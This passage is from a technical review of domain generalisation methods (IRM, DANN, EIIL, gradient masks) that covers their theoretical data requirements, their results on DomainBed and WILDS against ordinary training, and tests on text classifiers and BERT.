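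Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much data the best possible method would need. They assume that the data are Gaussian, that the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, and that environments differ only in how strongly the label influences each shortcut. The smallest eigenvalue of F must also be at least proportional to γ². If k of the d dimensions are invariant, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

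k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where E is the number of environments. Well below this number, no method can reliably find the invariant features. Halving γ quadruples the requirement, whereas halving the number of environments only doubles it. If the shortcuts have the same relation to the label everywhere, no amount of data is enough.

Zhou and colleagues' main theorem concerns computing time. In the datasets it covers, an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it could also find a hidden combination of a few inputs that predicts the label, a problem assumed to be hard. To this problem they add one shortcut, which depends on the label to a different degree in each environment. Two environments are enough for the result.

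The theorem assumes that the hidden combination is hard to find. The planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, motivates this assumption, but the assumption is not derived from it. The added shortcut is easy to detect because its correlation with the label varies. Finding any predictive combination at all is hard, and would be just as hard in a single environment without shortcuts.

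In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20% to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues then compared ERM and IRM on three image datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and sex as the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the shortcut is the background. These are the accuracies in the group of images where each model did worst, in per cent:

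| Dataset | Setting | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | γ = 0 | 54 | 61 |
| Colored MNIST | γ = 0.8 | 76 | 84 |
| CelebA | Strong shortcut | 76 | 82 |
| CelebA | Weak shortcut | 89 | 90 |
| Waterbirds | Strong shortcut | 68 | 74 |
| Waterbirds | Weak shortcut | 84 | 86 |

They present the second row for each dataset as the high-diversity case. But ERM, which ignores environment labels, improved by 13 to 22 points, so much of the gain probably came from a weaker shortcut. For CelebA and Waterbirds, they define the high-diversity setting as one with a weaker shortcut. In Colored MNIST, if the rate at which colour matches the label differs by 0.8 between two equally sized environments, colour matches the label in only 40% to 60% of the pooled data. Choe and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the average rate fixed.

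IRM's seven-point lead at γ = 0 also needs another explanation, because the environments don't differ and so provide no information for telling colour from shape. The penalty may have acted as a general regulariser.

### How many environments are enough?

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) studies a learner trained on environments drawn at random from a larger family. The paper assumes only that some allowed classifier has a tolerable error in every environment of the family. The learner must find a classifier whose error stays below a fixed limit in almost every environment, including new ones.

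The number of environments this requires depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. Suppose the error limit is 30%, with a margin of 5 percentage points. The allowed classifiers shatter a group of environments if, for every way of dividing the group into two parts, one of the classifiers has an error below 25% in every environment in the first part and above 30% in every environment in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest group they can shatter. If they shatter a group of ten hospitals, for example, we can't predict from a classifier's good results in nine whether it will succeed in the tenth, because one classifier with such results succeeds there and another fails.

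Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of environments, which match the dimension up to logarithmic factors. A learner can reach the upper bound by minimising its highest error in any training environment. The dimension is at most of order

v · log(1/margin),

where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the allowed classifiers can label in every possible way. It can be far smaller. If all the environments are sufficiently similar, the dimension is 1, however complex the classifiers are.

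The guarantee allows failure in a small share of environments, and it covers only new environments drawn in the same way as the training ones. Colored MNIST violates the second condition. Minimising the highest training error there would select colour, which is wrong at most 20% of the time in training, over the digit, which is wrong 25% of the time. A single training environment with the colours reversed would make the digit the better choice. If 5% of the environments in the family were reversed, a learner would need 59 random environments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

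These results assume plenty of data in each environment. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, a preprint, tries to calculate how much is needed for ordinary training. The proposed number of examples per environment has the form

N ≥ A/(ε²E) + B/ε,

where E is the number of environments and ε the acceptable excess in training loss. Adding environments reduces the number required in each, but never below B/ε. Zheng assumes two classes, a bounded loss, classifiers with a finite VC dimension, and labels that are rarely close to a coin toss. Each environment may have its own best classifier.

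The proof appears to contain an error. It claims that one classifier trained on all environments has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers, each trained on one environment. In fact, the single classifier's loss is at least as high. If half the environments attach the opposite labels to the same pictures, a single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many examples it sees, while the separate classifiers can be perfect. The result therefore depends on the assumption that one classifier is close to the best in every environment, which Zheng hoped to avoid.

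The bound for new environments also includes their average distance from the training environments, multiplied by about 2.8 for a loss between 0 and 1. In two-bit Colored MNIST, the distance is 0.57, which makes this term 1.6, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. Zheng acknowledges that more training data cannot remove this term.

A second preprint, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), studies training with a penalty on complex functions. Zheng assumes functions from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space and a bounded, convex loss that changes at a limited rate. The bound on the difference between training loss and loss in new environments shrinks as the penalty or the amount of data grows, but its distance term remains. A small difference is also of little use if a heavy penalty has made the training loss high.

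### Inferring the environments

Sometimes existing records can supply the environments. Choe and colleagues mention work by Teney and colleagues on answering questions about images, which formed environments from question types or from clusters of similar inputs. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), Creager and colleagues present EIIL, a method for data without such records. It looks for the division of the data that violates IRM's requirement most strongly:

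1. Train a reference model on the pooled data with ERM, then freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM on the two inferred environments.

If the reference model classifies an example correctly, scaling up its prediction would lower the loss, so the example contributes a negative derivative, while a misclassified example contributes a positive one. These derivatives cancel when both kinds of example are in the same environment. If every example has equal weight in the total, the penalty is highest when one environment contains all the correctly classified examples and the other contains all the errors.

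In Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on colour, so the first inferred environment contains the images whose colour matches the label and the second contains the rest. Colour therefore predicts the label correctly for 100% of images in one environment and 0% in the other, a gap of 100 points, compared with 10 between the original environments. The digit predicts the label correctly for 75% of images in both. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that EIIL did about as well on Colored MNIST as IRM with the original environment labels.

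Creager and colleagues also found that inferred environments gave better results than hand-made ones on a simulated regression, but that the method worked only if the reference model relied on the shortcut. In the version of Colored MNIST where colour matches the label 60% of the time on average, an ordinary model mostly follows shape. This suggests that EIIL would make shape look unstable and colour look invariant, so IRM would keep the wrong feature.

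*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) suggests the same method for making models fairer when nobody has recorded the demographic groups. The inferred groups again depend on which errors the reference model makes.

### Why inference needs an assumption

Lin and colleagues' proof that pooled data cannot reveal the invariant features also applies to EIIL. Colored MNIST and their dataset MCOLOR look the same when pooled, and the reference model relies on colour in both, so EIIL divides them the same way and keeps the digit each time. This is correct for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR, where the digit is the spurious feature.

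A calculation with two bits shows how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose a rule gives the shared answer whenever digit and colour agree. When they conflict, the rule has to follow one of them, and the pooled data don't indicate which dataset the example came from. Following the digit in 54% of conflicts gives a test accuracy of 45% in both datasets. Any other share lowers the accuracy in one of them, so no rule of this kind can match random guessing in both datasets.

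The missing information has to come from outside the pooled inputs and labels. The date or place of each photograph could provide it if the shortcut varied with date or place and the invariant feature did not. Otherwise, the user has to assume something about the shortcut. With EIIL, the user assumes that ordinary training relies on it.

### Every example as its own environment

The AND-mask can work without environment labels by comparing the gradients of individual examples. Parascandolo and colleagues did this in their CIFAR-10 experiments, arguing that each photograph was taken in a different physical setting.

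This approach assumes that one function gives the correct label for every example, so a feature that determines the label fits all the examples, while a shortcut fails on some. Suppose Colored MNIST had no flipped labels and colour matched the label 85% of the time. If a model's weights started at zero, the gradient step from every example would increase the digit's weight, but only 85% of the steps would increase colour's weight. The average sign of the steps would be 1 for the digit and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 for colour, so any threshold above 0.7 would block colour and keep the digit.

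Label noise can reverse this result. In the original Colored MNIST, the digit matches the label only 75% of the time, so its average sign is 0.5, while colour's is still 0.7. A threshold between these values keeps colour and blocks the digit, and a lower one keeps both, so no threshold keeps only the digit. The mask would also favour colour on MCOLOR, which has the same pooled data, but there colour is the right feature to keep. EIIL discards the feature that predicts the label best, whereas the single-example mask keeps it, so the two methods depend on opposite assumptions.

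Parascandolo and colleagues got good results on CIFAR-10 after randomising 25% of the labels, using a threshold of only 0.2. In a batch of 80 photographs, this threshold requires the gradients from at least 48 to share a sign. The mask would still block about 91% of updates with random signs, which helps explain why it prevented memorisation. However, a shortcut that fits more than 60% of the examples could also pass, and the experiment included no known shortcut to test this.

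IRM cannot treat each example as its own environment when labels are noisy, because the best classifier for a single example is certain of that example's label. A digit predictor with the correct confidence of 75% would therefore receive a penalty on every image. Only a constant output of zero or near-certain memorised answers could avoid this penalty.

Parascandolo and colleagues point out a practical obstacle to treating each training example as its own environment in DANN: the domain classifier would need one output per example, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Even with such a classifier, features that contained no information about which photograph they came from would have to be the same for every photograph, so they could not distinguish a cat from a truck.

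## Do these methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

On the standard image benchmarks, IRM and DANN rarely do better than ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed this in 2020 with DomainBed, a software package that runs every method with the same networks, data and number of attempts. Earlier papers had used different networks and ways of choosing settings, which made their scores hard to compare. Researchers still disagree about what the result means. The methods may not work, most benchmarks may contain no shortcut worth removing, or pretraining may matter more than the training objective.

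### DomainBed

The first release of DomainBed contains seven datasets:

- Colored MNIST, with three environments in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time
- Rotated MNIST, with digits turned by six different angles
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which show objects in several styles
- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs
- Terra Incognita, which uses the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues

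Each test holds out one environment and trains on the others. For each method and held-out environment, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in total.

They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations:

1. **Training environments:** Set aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and pick the network with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
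2. **Leave one environment out:** Train once for each training environment, leaving that environment out and testing on it. Pick the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training environments. This assumes that all environments, including the test one, come from a common family.
3. **Test environment:** Pick the network with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. DomainBed checks each combination only once, at the end of training, so a method cannot use test data to decide when to stop.

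Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the third way to show what a method could achieve with good settings, but they do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because in practice nobody has labelled test data. They consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since any such rule involves an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments.

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM model had a higher average accuracy than the best published method on each of the four datasets for which they list earlier results. It scored 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example, and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that a larger network (ResNet-50), random changes to the training images and careful tuning account for most of this. These improvements may also have left less for DANN to improve. With the smaller ResNet-18, Sicilia and colleagues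 had found DANN two points better than ERM on PACS, but in DomainBed it scored 84.6% on that dataset, about a point below ERM.

Shahtalebi and colleagues list updated DomainBed scores alongside their results for the two gradient masks. These figures from 2021 are average accuracies on held-out environments, in per cent:

| Method | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test environment | Seven datasets, settings chosen on training environments | Seven datasets, settings chosen on test environment |
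|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Conditional DANN | 51.7 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| AND-mask | 51.3 | 58.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| SAND-mask | 51.8 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 67.2 |

ERM has the highest average over the seven datasets under both ways of choosing settings. IRM leads ERM by ten points on Colored MNIST, but only when the settings are chosen using test data, and its deficits on other datasets outweigh that lead. The largest deficit is on DomainNet, where IRM scored 28.0% and ERM 41.3%.

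IRM's averages are not very stable, however. In the first release of DomainBed, IRM scored 36.0% on DomainNet with settings chosen on the test environment, and averaged 69.2% over all seven datasets, slightly above ERM's 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average trails ERM's by 1.8 points in the first release and 3.7 in the second. DANN's only consistent advantage was on VLCS, where it led ERM by one to two points in both releases.

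### Held-out training data reward the shortcut

Colored MNIST shows why the choice of settings can decide the ranking. Its hardest test trains on the other environments and tests on the one with reversed colours. On images held back from the training environments, a network that follows colour can reach 85% accuracy, while one that uses only shape can reach at most 75%. Choosing settings by accuracy on these images therefore makes an IRM run that learns to ignore colour less likely to be selected. This explains why IRM scored only 10.2% in that test with settings chosen this way, even though some of the 20 runs in the search did far better.

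The other two tests on Colored MNIST are much easier because the training data then includes the reversed environment. When the 90% environment is held out, colour matches the label in 80% of one training environment and 10% of the other, or 45% overall, so colour is almost useless and ERM learns shape. ERM scored 71.7% and 72.9% in these two tests and 10.0% in the hardest one. Its average of 51.5% is more than 20 points away from each of these scores.

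*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. Adding a fourth environment brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy when colour mostly contradicted the label there, as it does in the reversed environment, but not when colour matched the label 70% of the time. By simple averaging, colour matches the label in 63% of the training images in the first case and 80% in the second, while shape matches it in 75% in both.

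Leaving out one training environment at a time does not solve the problem. With only two training environments, each trial run trains on just one, so IRM cannot compare environments. In the hardest test, a colour rule learned in one training environment also works in the other, and both ERM and IRM again scored 10.0%. In the other two tests, a colour rule learned in one training environment is only 10% to 20% accurate in the other, so settings under which the network learns nothing and scores 50% look better than settings under which it learns well. This probably explains why the accuracy of ERM and IRM in these two tests fell from over 70% to between 46% and 50%.

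Choosing settings this way also showed that DANN can be very unstable. Its average accuracy on Rotated MNIST fell to 89.1%, from about 98% with the other two selection methods, and at one angle it scored 78.1% with a standard error of 16.5 points.

How settings are chosen matters for photographs too. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 46.1% with settings chosen on the training environments and 53.0% with settings chosen on the test environment. This seven-point gap is more than twice as large as any gap between ERM and the other five methods on this dataset when settings are chosen the same way.

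### WILDS

Many of DomainBed's environments are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons rather than rely on photographs. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) instead assembled ten datasets from real applications. One contains tissue slides from five hospitals, another pictures from 323 camera traps, and a third product reviews by 2,586 people. Each example has an environment label, partly so that researchers can try methods that learn invariant features, such as DANN.

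Some of the datasets test a model in new environments, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. Others test it on groups that were present in training, sometimes in small numbers, and score it by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. For example, a model that identifies land use in satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

Ordinary training performed substantially worse outside the training distribution than within it on all ten datasets. The existing methods that Koh and colleagues tried, including IRM, did not close this gap. Zhu and colleagues cite this work and a 2022 paper by Sagawa and colleagues as further evidence that ordinary training on pooled data is hard to beat.

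Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which ordinary training loses a lot of accuracy. They rejected one for classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative across product categories because the loss was small. A similarly small loss may help explain why DANN gained only 0.2 points on average when Ganin and colleagues had earlier tested it on the same kind of task.

But a large loss does not prove that a better predictor exists. The images from a new hospital or camera may simply be harder to classify, or may require features that could not be learned from the training images. WILDS shows that ordinary training is far from perfect in practice, but it does not show how much any method could gain from environment labels alone.

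### Scores since 2025

Recent papers still list IRM and DANN, but often with old scores. For example, in August 2026 Sazdar and colleagues listed averages of 62.5% for IRM and 63.1% for DANN, which match the averages of DomainBed's 2020 scores on its five datasets not based on MNIST. ERM averaged 63.8% on those datasets in 2020, compared with 65.7% for the ERM network that Sazdar and colleagues trained themselves. Most of the current gap between ERM and the other two methods therefore seems to come from retraining only ERM with newer techniques.

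A retrained IRM or DANN might gain as much as ERM has, but more recent work gives little reason to expect either to overtake ERM. Zhu and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Teterwak and colleagues, which reports that ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains claimed before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. The paper introduces a similar benchmark for models that combine several types of data, with nine methods designed for that purpose.

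### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM can fail even with unlimited data, which supports the view that IRM itself is at fault. But with some settings, IRM models trained on Colored MNIST rely little on colour, and DomainBed's other datasets may not contain a comparable spurious correlation.

Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why ERM does well on such datasets. They compare two ideal classifiers. One sees only the input, like a classifier trained with ERM on pooled data. The other also receives some information about the environment, such as a description of the image style. If R_pool and R_info are their error rates, then

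E[γ · 1(they disagree)] ≤ R_pool − R_info ≤ Pr(they disagree).

The margin γ is the difference in probability between the two most likely labels, given the input and the information about the environment. If the two classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs, and the margin is 0.4 on all of those inputs, the information about the environment lowers the error rate by 4 to 10 percentage points. If the classifiers never disagree, it doesn't lower the error rate.

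On most image benchmarks, the correct label should almost never depend on the environment, because a photograph of a dog and a cartoon of a dog are both labelled "dog". A single classifier can then be the best one in every environment, and pooling the data loses nothing. In language tasks the labels can vary, since people disagree about whether a given sentence is offensive. The theorem concerns ideal classifiers and the average over randomly drawn environments, so it does not guarantee that a network trained on a few thousand photographs and paintings will recognise a sketch.

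Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* When researchers compare many models on a benchmark, those with higher accuracy in the training environments usually have higher accuracy in the test environment, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If the benchmark penalised reliance on shortcuts, models that gained training accuracy by using them should do worse in the test environment.

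The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows what such a penalty requires. The calculation is not from the paper. Take a model that follows colour in a share t of the cases where digit and colour conflict, and follows the digit in the rest. Its accuracy in the training environments is 75% + 10%·t. If colour matches the label in a share q of the test images, its test accuracy is

75% + t·(q − 75%).

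In the original test environment, q is 10%, so each point of training accuracy gained from colour lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. If q were 80%, colour would be less reliable than it was on average in training, but each point gained in training would still add half a point at test, and the benchmark would show accuracy on the line. Following the shortcut lowers test accuracy only if the shortcut becomes less reliable than the invariant feature.

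The latest version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. It also surveys leading datasets and finds accuracy on the line in most of them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for judging methods like IRM, and recommend looking for events that disrupted existing correlations, such as a pandemic.

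Averages can also hide a harmful shortcut. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher training accuracy did worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the test set, in benchmarks that show accuracy on the line overall. Such a search can turn up some examples by chance, but the researchers report that the examples within a group are similar in meaning, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

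Suppose, for example, that a test set has two groups of images. Colour matches the label in 90% of the larger group, which makes up 85% of the test set, and in only 10% of the smaller group. If a classifier switches from using shape to using colour, its overall accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, but its accuracy on the smaller group falls from 75% to 10%.

Colored MNIST is also unusual in its label noise. Colour can predict the label better than shape there only because a quarter of the labels don't match the shape. When Choe and colleagues removed the flipped labels, ERM did slightly better than IRM. Photographs of common objects usually have correct labels, so an object's shape should predict the label at least as well as its background does, and ERM should be less likely to rely on the background.

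Even if the criticism of the benchmarks is right, IRM and DANN might not beat ordinary training on better ones. The hardest Colored MNIST test has the kind of reversal that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues ask for, and all six methods failed it without access to test data. A benchmark with a harmful shortcut could reveal an advantage for these methods, but researchers would still need a reliable way to choose the methods' settings.

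### Does pretraining matter more?

Except on the two MNIST datasets, DomainBed starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation does not address pretrained weights, although they could give a model information about the supposedly unseen test environment.

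The scores on PACS are consistent with this concern. ERM classified 97.2% of photographs correctly after training only on paintings, cartoons and sketches, but 79.3% of sketches when those were held out instead. The network had already seen photographs in pretraining, though they may also be easier to classify in any case. ERM, IRM and DANN scored within a point of each other on photographs, while on sketches IRM was three points below ERM and DANN was almost six below.

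In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted a pretrained network's features for PACS images. Images of the same class were scattered but still connected across styles, including a style held out for testing. After ordinary training on the other three styles, the features were more scattered, and many images of different classes were mixed together. Their method therefore keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network and draws images of the same class together, whatever their style. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on five benchmarks, even without environment labels.

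This suggests that success depends partly on preserving what the network learned in pretraining, which neither IRM's penalty nor DANN's domain classifier does. But the plots cover only one dataset, and a fair test of the explanation would vary the pretraining and the objective independently.

Pretraining also cannot prevent every case of shortcut learning. In Colored MNIST, a network that recognised every digit perfectly would still lower its training loss by using colour, because colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen criticising the field's tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. He says that models need to be more robust to spurious correlations in some critical situations.

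### When a shortcut is worth using

Discarding a shortcut also has a cost, and on many benchmarks that cost may be larger than the benefit. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study what happens when some of the causes of Y are missing from the data. Another variable may then serve as a proxy for the missing cause, even though its relation to Y can change. In their example,

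Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The model can observe C₂ and X, but not C₁. X does not cause Y, but it carries information about C₁.

Zuo and Wang simulated this example, but the main results also follow from a short calculation for models fitted to undisturbed data. The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂ itself, with a mean squared error of 2. The best prediction from both variables is 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X, with an error of 1.5. The table shows what happens to these two models when the environment changes by an amount δ:

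| Change in the test environment | Error using C₂ only | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The mean of C₁ rises by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |
| X receives extra noise of variance δ² | 2 | 1.5 + δ²/4 |

If C₁ shifts, using the proxy X is always better, and the advantage grows with the size of the shift. If X becomes noisier, using it helps only if the variance of the extra noise is below 2. A model that never uses X is protected from extreme disturbances of X, but in milder conditions it is less accurate than a model that uses X.

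The example is also difficult for IRM. If the mean of C₁ differs between training environments, so does the average of Y at any given value of C₂. C₂ then violates IRM's requirement, although it is a true cause of Y and its effect never changes. Zuo and Wang argue that missing causes of this kind help explain why models restricted to causal or invariant features often fail to beat ERM, even when the test environment is very different from the training environments.

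Their method decides in each new environment whether to use the proxy. It fits one model for each set of variables on the pooled data and learns from the training environments which properties of the inputs indicate that a proxy has become unreliable. In the example, extra noise raises the variance of X, while a shift in the mean of C₁ doesn't change it. This difference is visible in unlabelled data from the new environment. The method therefore needs more information than IRM, and the proxy must have failed in some of its training environments.

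In simulations and two applications, the method predicted better than models with a fixed choice of variables, including causal and invariant ones. The gains on census income data, one of the two applications, were small. Zuo and Wang also prove that unlabelled data are sometimes not enough. For example, the mean of X may rise by 2 because C₁ shifted or because people changed how they measure X. The inputs look the same in both cases, but the model should use X in the first and ignore it in the second.

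## Do they work on text and language models?

IRM has removed shortcuts from text classifiers when researchers built the training environments around a known shortcut. The gains were large for small linear classifiers trained on noisy labels, and much smaller for whole language models trained on mostly correct labels. With natural environments, such as the reviewers in WILDS, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. Researchers working on large language models have used both IRM and domain-adversarial training, but mostly for purposes other than removing shortcuts.

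### Three ways to create a shortcut

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues compare IRM with ERM on three tasks: separating helpful from unhelpful book reviews, sorting news articles into four subjects, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They use DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model from 2019, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and train only a linear classifier on these numbers.

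The researchers create shortcuts in three ways, each with two training environments:

- **From the label:** They insert a word that signals the class, such as "sun" or "moon", before common function words throughout the text. It matches the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other. They also add 20% label noise to the training data.
- **By confounding:** A hidden variable influences the label and also determines the inserted word. The word misreports this variable in 1% of texts in one environment and 10% in the other.
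- **By selection:** They insert nothing, but choose texts so that an existing property fits the label in 70% or 90% of cases. For example, most of the helpful reviews have high star ratings, and most of the romances have long descriptions.

The test set inverts each shortcut, so that a model relying on it gets a misleading signal. These are the average accuracies over three runs, in per cent:

| Shortcut and task | ERM, training conditions | IRM, training conditions | ERM, shortcut inverted | IRM, shortcut inverted |
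|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the label: reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| From the label: news | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| From the label: films | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding: reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding: news | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding: films | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection: reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection: news | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
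| Selection: films | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine inverted tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower under training conditions. In the inverted tests, IRM's accuracy stayed between 64% and 84% while ERM's ranged from 12% to 76%, so the size of the gain depended mostly on how badly ERM did.

Label noise explains part of ERM's failure. The appendix gives results for the shortcut generated from the label, with and without noise. IRM's penalty weight λ is 100 here, as in the main results:

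| Task | ERM, no noise | IRM, no noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 41.2 | 67.6 | 6.1 | 67.2 |
| News | 80.7 | 73.3 | 30.9 | 80.5 |
| Films | 51.6 | 68.5 | 7.5 | 73.8 |

As in Colored MNIST, label noise made ERM rely more on the shortcut. On news articles with clean labels, ERM was seven points more accurate than IRM. On reviews, ERM relied on the shortcut even without noise, probably because helpfulness is harder to judge from the text.

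Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between the two environments, keeping the average match rate at 85% for the shortcuts from labels and selection. IRM often started improving with even a small gap, and its accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

These results are weaker because the researchers chose λ = 100 from four values by its accuracy on inverted data, which a user would not have. Other values usually gave similar results, but raising λ from 100 to 125 lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2% on news articles with a selection shortcut and 20% label noise. In the same search, ERM did better than IRM in every confounding test, which contradicts the main results and the paper's own description. The three confounding rows in the first table are therefore less certain than the others.

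### Gender and actors' names

Two further tests used the same frozen model with shortcuts that were less artificial. One used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled by profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a profession with mostly male biographies from one with mostly female biographies. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender typical of their profession, compared with none in the test set.

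Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), presumably because dissimilar professions are easy to tell apart without using gender. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Gender and profession are correlated in the original biographies, but the researchers strengthened the correlation by resampling and flipped 25% of the training labels. In a single run with six professions, ERM still scored 70.6% when the gender link was inverted, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue.

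The other test put actors' names into 5% of film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name signalled a positive review and Adam Sandler's a negative one, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No name inserted | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name matches the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

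IRM reduced the influence of the names but made the classifier less accurate on unaltered reviews. A misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive reviews by 5.1, a difference not visible in IRM's average. The classifier had therefore started to associate Sandler's name with positive reviews. With λ at 10, overall accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's (74.5% against 73.9%), but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

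### Training the whole model

Tests with a linear classifier on frozen features cannot show how IRM behaves when the language model itself is trained. The classifier has 768 weights for a two-class task and tens of thousands of examples, so it has little capacity to memorise noisy labels, and such memorisation is one of the main ways IRM fails in large networks. It also cannot learn new features that represent the shortcut differently or capture more of the text's meaning.

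In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, and trained all of its weights. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They never used test data with a reversed shortcut to choose when to stop training.

They first put one of three artificial tokens in front of the second sentence. The token matched the label in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at three match rates, together with the results of a model trained without tokens:

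| Share of tokens matching the label | ERM | IRM | Trained without tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| 33% | 85.2 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| 0% | 79.2 | 83.5 | 88.9 |

Even when every token was misleading, ERM still classified 79% of examples correctly. BERT can predict about 90% of the labels correctly from the sentences alone, so a token that matches the label 80% of the time is useful but not essential. IRM closed a little under half of the accuracy gap between ERM and the model trained without tokens.

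Dranker and colleagues then studied shortcuts already present in the data. For instance, the second sentence often contradicts the first when it contains a negation, and often follows from the first when the two share many words. To build environments, they trained a separate model on only the shortcut, such as the second sentence without the first. They counted examples that this model confidently got right as aligned with the shortcut, and those it confidently got wrong as misaligned. They mixed aligned and misaligned examples in ratios of 70:30 and 90:10, and added examples that the model did not classify confidently.

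For shortcuts in the second sentence, IRM raised accuracy on misaligned examples from 62.6% to 65.1%, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% on aligned examples and from 84.5% to 82.6% on neutral ones. For word overlap, IRM raised the score on misaligned examples from 62.7 to 64.1 on a measure that weights the classes equally. Both gains are modest given that IRM's results had standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.9 points across random seeds.

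Part of the remaining error may come from the examples themselves, since all five annotators agreed on only 38% of the misaligned examples, compared with 60% of the aligned ones. The gain did not carry over to HANS, a separate test of shortcuts based on word overlap. On HANS examples where the second sentence does not follow from the first, both methods were wrong more than 94% of the time, and IRM did slightly worse than ERM.

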